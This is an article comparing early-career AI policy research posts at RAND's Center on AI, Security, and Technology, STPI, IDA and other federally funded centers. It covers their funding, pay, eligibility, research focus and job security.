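Researchers at RAND's AI center can spend nearly all their time on AI and related security problems, which is unlikely at STPI. This is the best reason to start at RAND for someone who cares mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. But RAND's residencies require a doctorate or several years' experience, so new graduates are more likely to be choosing between STPI and RAND's fellowship, which typically lasts six months.

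### Who pays for RAND's AI policy work

RAND, which managed STPI until 2003, is a nonprofit that runs four FFRDCs. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors one, and the Army, the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of War sponsor the others, according to RAND. Outside these centers, RAND studies health, education, employment and infrastructure. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, lists revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025, with about 71% from US federal agencies and 19% from donors and foundations.

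Donors matter much more to RAND's AI work, which is done mainly at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST succeeded the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), the name in many older job notices, and is not an FFRDC. RAND describes much of its research as "independently initiated and supported by donors", so it can use donated money to study questions it chooses without waiting for a client to ask. RAND's revenue figures cover the whole organization, so they don't show how much of CAST's income comes from donors.

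Several of these donors give specifically to reduce the risks of advanced AI. RAND names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Good Ventures and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of the division that contains CAST. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and Matheny allocated it to TASP. A separate $2.5 million gift in May 2025 came on the same terms, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Part of it went to a technology policy training program.

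A larger sum supports Canary, RAND's joint project with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The project aims to develop ways to evaluate models before companies release them, according to RAND's *Canary*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund housed at TED, helped raise about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. Most of the other $21 million presumably went to RAND.

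CAST's researchers also do some work for clients. According to an older listing, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, fellows could spend up to one day a week on it, which suggests that donors paid for most of their time.

### Entry posts at RAND

The fellowship has the loosest entry requirements. It is open to anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, according to *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a third-party listing visible in May 2026. Fellows typically work for six months, full-time or part-time, and RAND can renew the post for up to three years. In the United States they receive a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000, presumably at an annual rate, plus help with health and dental insurance. They can work remotely or in a RAND office, preferably in Washington or San Francisco. An AI system wrote the listing's text, so these terms are worth confirming with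 RAND.

RAND's residencies are salaried research jobs for people with more training. *AI Policy Resident* (2026), a RAND job notice from April, offers a renewable three-year term. Residents at the associate level earn $110,900 to $152,500 and need a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. Specialists earn $126,400 to $183,300 and need three more years' experience with each degree. Applicants must also have done research or analysis on AI, emerging technologies or their governance, so a new PhD in an unrelated science would probably not qualify.

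These terms change quickly. In 2025 RAND advertised a similar residency for one year at a time, renewable up to three, with associate pay of $115,400 to $167,300. RAND's January 2026 notice, *AI Policy Research Resident*, listed a pay range starting at $88,000, so that post may have been open to more junior candidates.

RAND's research analyst post looks like the best fit for a new master's graduate, though the clearest example is a listing from April 2025. RAND wanted analysts to build models and forecasts on subjects such as export controls and AI chips. Applicants needed a relevant master's degree, a bachelor's degree with five years' experience, or an equivalent. The lowest of five grades paid $70,400 to $96,800, and the term was one year, renewable for two more. Any current version would be on RAND's jobs portal.

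The fellowship is the only realistic route for a new graduate with just a bachelor's degree, who must compete for it with people who have worked for years. Such a graduate may want to ask RAND how many recent fellows came straight from college.

### What RAND studies

RAND's research addresses the misuse of AI much more directly than STPI's public work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) measured how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. RAND did the study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers recruited 157 participants, gave half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and set everyone the same kinds of hacking challenges.

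Access to AI made little statistically significant difference to whether participants could complete a whole attack. In the easiest of three attack exercises, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the researchers say there is limited evidence that it helped novices more. Almost everyone failed the harder exercises. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, so its results probably understate what attackers can do with today's much stronger models.

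Other projects are more theoretical. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how long governments can keep dangerous AI abilities from people they don't trust. As hardware and algorithms improve, an ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people have reason to acquire it, and enforcement becomes harder. Sytsma concludes that export controls can delay the spread of an ability but may not contain it permanently, and that governments should use the delay to build defenses and to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn the ability into harm.

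The 2025 residency notice also lists a paper on the national security problems of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) and a response to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. STPI's staff often analyze such comments for the government, so a junior researcher at RAND may help write the kind of document that an STPI fellow has to summarize.

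### Other federally funded centers

IDA's defense-oriented Systems and Analyses Center is an option for graduates with strong quantitative skills. IDA runs a three-year Data Science Fellowship for recent bachelor's and master's graduates who can program and know statistics or applied mathematics. Fellows may study military personnel, evaluate defense investments in fields such as autonomous systems, or assess agencies' computing systems. Any machine learning they use is mostly a tool for answering defense questions. IDA advertised the fellowship at $103,000 for 2026, with citizenship and clearance requirements.

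MITRE, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs for several agencies, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of ways attackers can target AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Pentagon, and the institute's AI work focuses on making systems reliable and secure. Both probably suit computer scientists and engineers better than people who want to write policy. An AI job at either could involve no policy work, so applicants may want to read the duties of each opening closely.

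### What career advisers recommend

*AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes RAND in its list of top organizations for AI policy research. The list does not include STPI, IDA, MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute, though 80,000 Hours notes that it isn't exhaustive. The guide also recommends looking into STPI's fellowship as a way to enter policy work, which suggests that 80,000 Hours sees STPI as a good place to learn but not as a leading center of AI research. 80,000 Hours' view of RAND is not fully independent, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports RAND's AI work.

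Supporters of the RAND route argue that AI is developing quickly, that policymakers will need outside help with it, and that researchers must start work before anyone asks them to. 80,000 Hours cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. Once interest grew, its researchers testified to Congress, and its founding director became an adviser to the president. On this view, someone who spends the next two years mostly on health programs or space policy may lack expertise in AI when the government makes its most important decisions about it.

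RAND's record gives this argument some support. According to its 2025 recruiting notice for a residency, former staff have moved to the National Security Council, Congress, the American and British AI safety institutes, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the notice doesn't give the number of people who made these moves or the experience they already had when they joined RAND. 80,000 Hours also reports that several experts warn much AI governance research may prove useless, so working on AI full-time doesn't guarantee influence.

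80,000 Hours' general advice is more favorable to STPI. Its February 2026 article *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* says that most entry-level policy jobs won't focus on AI but can still prepare people for better ones. It recommends jobs where beginners can build a network, produce publications or memos, and watch policymaking up close. STPI offers much of this. But the article also advises people who expect the key decisions within a few years to avoid long prerequisites such as PhDs. Former STPI fellows who return as researchers usually do so after a doctorate, so for people with short timelines, the fellowship makes more sense as a two-year post than as the start of a career at STPI.

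### How STPI compares

| | STPI fellowship | RAND's CAST | IDA Data Science Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on AI | 6–13% of STPI's projects, fiscal 2024 | Nearly all, in AI posts (inferred) | Varies; mostly as a tool (inferred) |
| Main audience | OSTP and other agencies | Governments, companies and the public | Mostly the Pentagon (inferred) |
| Choice of questions | Sponsors | Often RAND, with donors' money | Mostly sponsors |
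| Publication | Some work stays private | Open publication is RAND's policy | Depends on the project (inferred) |
| Length | 2 years | Fellowship: typically 6 months, up to 3 years; residency: 3 years (2026) | 3 years |
| Pay | $70,000–81,000 (2025) | Fellowship: $40,000–200,000; residency: $110,900–183,300 (2026) | $103,000 (2026) |
| Citizenship and clearance | US citizens eligible for classified access | Fellowship: must be able to get a clearance; residency: preferred | Citizenship and clearance requirements |

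The largest and best-supported difference between RAND and STPI is how much time staff spend on AI, although RAND doesn't publish a count of its staff's hours. Some of CAST's research is on biological threats, but its AI residencies and analyst posts are explicitly about AI. The best argument for STPI is that a beginner needs to learn how to do policy research, and can learn that on any subject. This is a good reason to choose STPI over another general policy job, but a weaker reason to turn down an AI post at RAND.

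STPI has a stronger claim to being close to decision-makers, because the law requires it to do the work OSTP's director specifies. RAND says the White House, federal agencies, foreign governments and industry regularly use its center's research, but it has to persuade them to pay attention. STPI's advantage is smaller on AI, where its main client has been NSF. RAND's researchers can also take the same findings to Congress, the British government and AI companies, which makes RAND attractive to someone who doesn't want to depend on one administration's interest.

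RAND's researchers have more freedom to publish. In testimony to Congress, Matheny described a policy of publishing findings openly, disclosing who paid for published research and protecting researchers' independence. Junior staff still can't freely choose their subjects. The 2025 notice offers only "some ability" to match projects to a person's interests. Donors also influence which questions RAND can afford to study. STPI could reply that private advice can be franker and may reach an official who would never read a public report. That is plausible but hard to check, and it doesn't help a fellow who needs published work to show an employer.

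Neither employer offers much job security. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) reported that RAND announced 192 layoffs in October 2025, including policy analysts and researchers at its headquarters. It is unclear whether CAST lost anyone, but RAND was advertising CAST residencies again by January 2026. Donations may protect CAST from federal cuts but leave it dependent on a few donors. CAST is also developing "AI analysts" to do its research "at machine speed and scale", which could reduce the need for junior staff.

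IDA has had its own losses. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the civilian staff of its weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended all of IDA's work for that office. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that IDA's president told staff the organization could not sustain its current size and that the loss "impacts all of IDA". STPI has a different client, but it also faces the proposed NSF funding cut. Even so, a two-year post at STPI is a firmer offer than six months at RAND with a possible renewal.

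The STPI fellowship can also lead to RAND. A fellow with a master's degree leaves one year short of the minimum experience for RAND's 2026 residency, and one with only a bachelor's degree leaves three years short. Both are closer to qualifying for the residency than for STPI's own analyst job. This assumes RAND counts the fellowship as relevant experience, which seems likely if the fellow has worked on AI or another emerging technology.

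The table makes pay look more important than it is, because RAND's residents are more experienced than STPI's fellows. In 2025 RAND's lowest analyst grade started at $70,400, almost the same as STPI's fellowship. For new PhDs, STPI's 2026 analyst job started at about $2,000 more than RAND's residency. The Data Science Fellowship does pay more to people with similar degrees, with an advertised salary 27% above the top of STPI's 2025 range. STPI's advantage over that fellowship is that its fellows study science policy and don't need to know how to code.

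Only US citizens can become STPI fellows. RAND prefers residents who can get a US clearance but doesn't require it, so noncitizens with the right to work in the United States can probably apply. Its fellowship does require applicants to be able to get a clearance, but British citizens and people who have lived in the United Kingdom for at least 12 months can qualify through the British system. For US citizens, STPI's security investigation may be a small advantage, since it could make a later move into a national security job easier.
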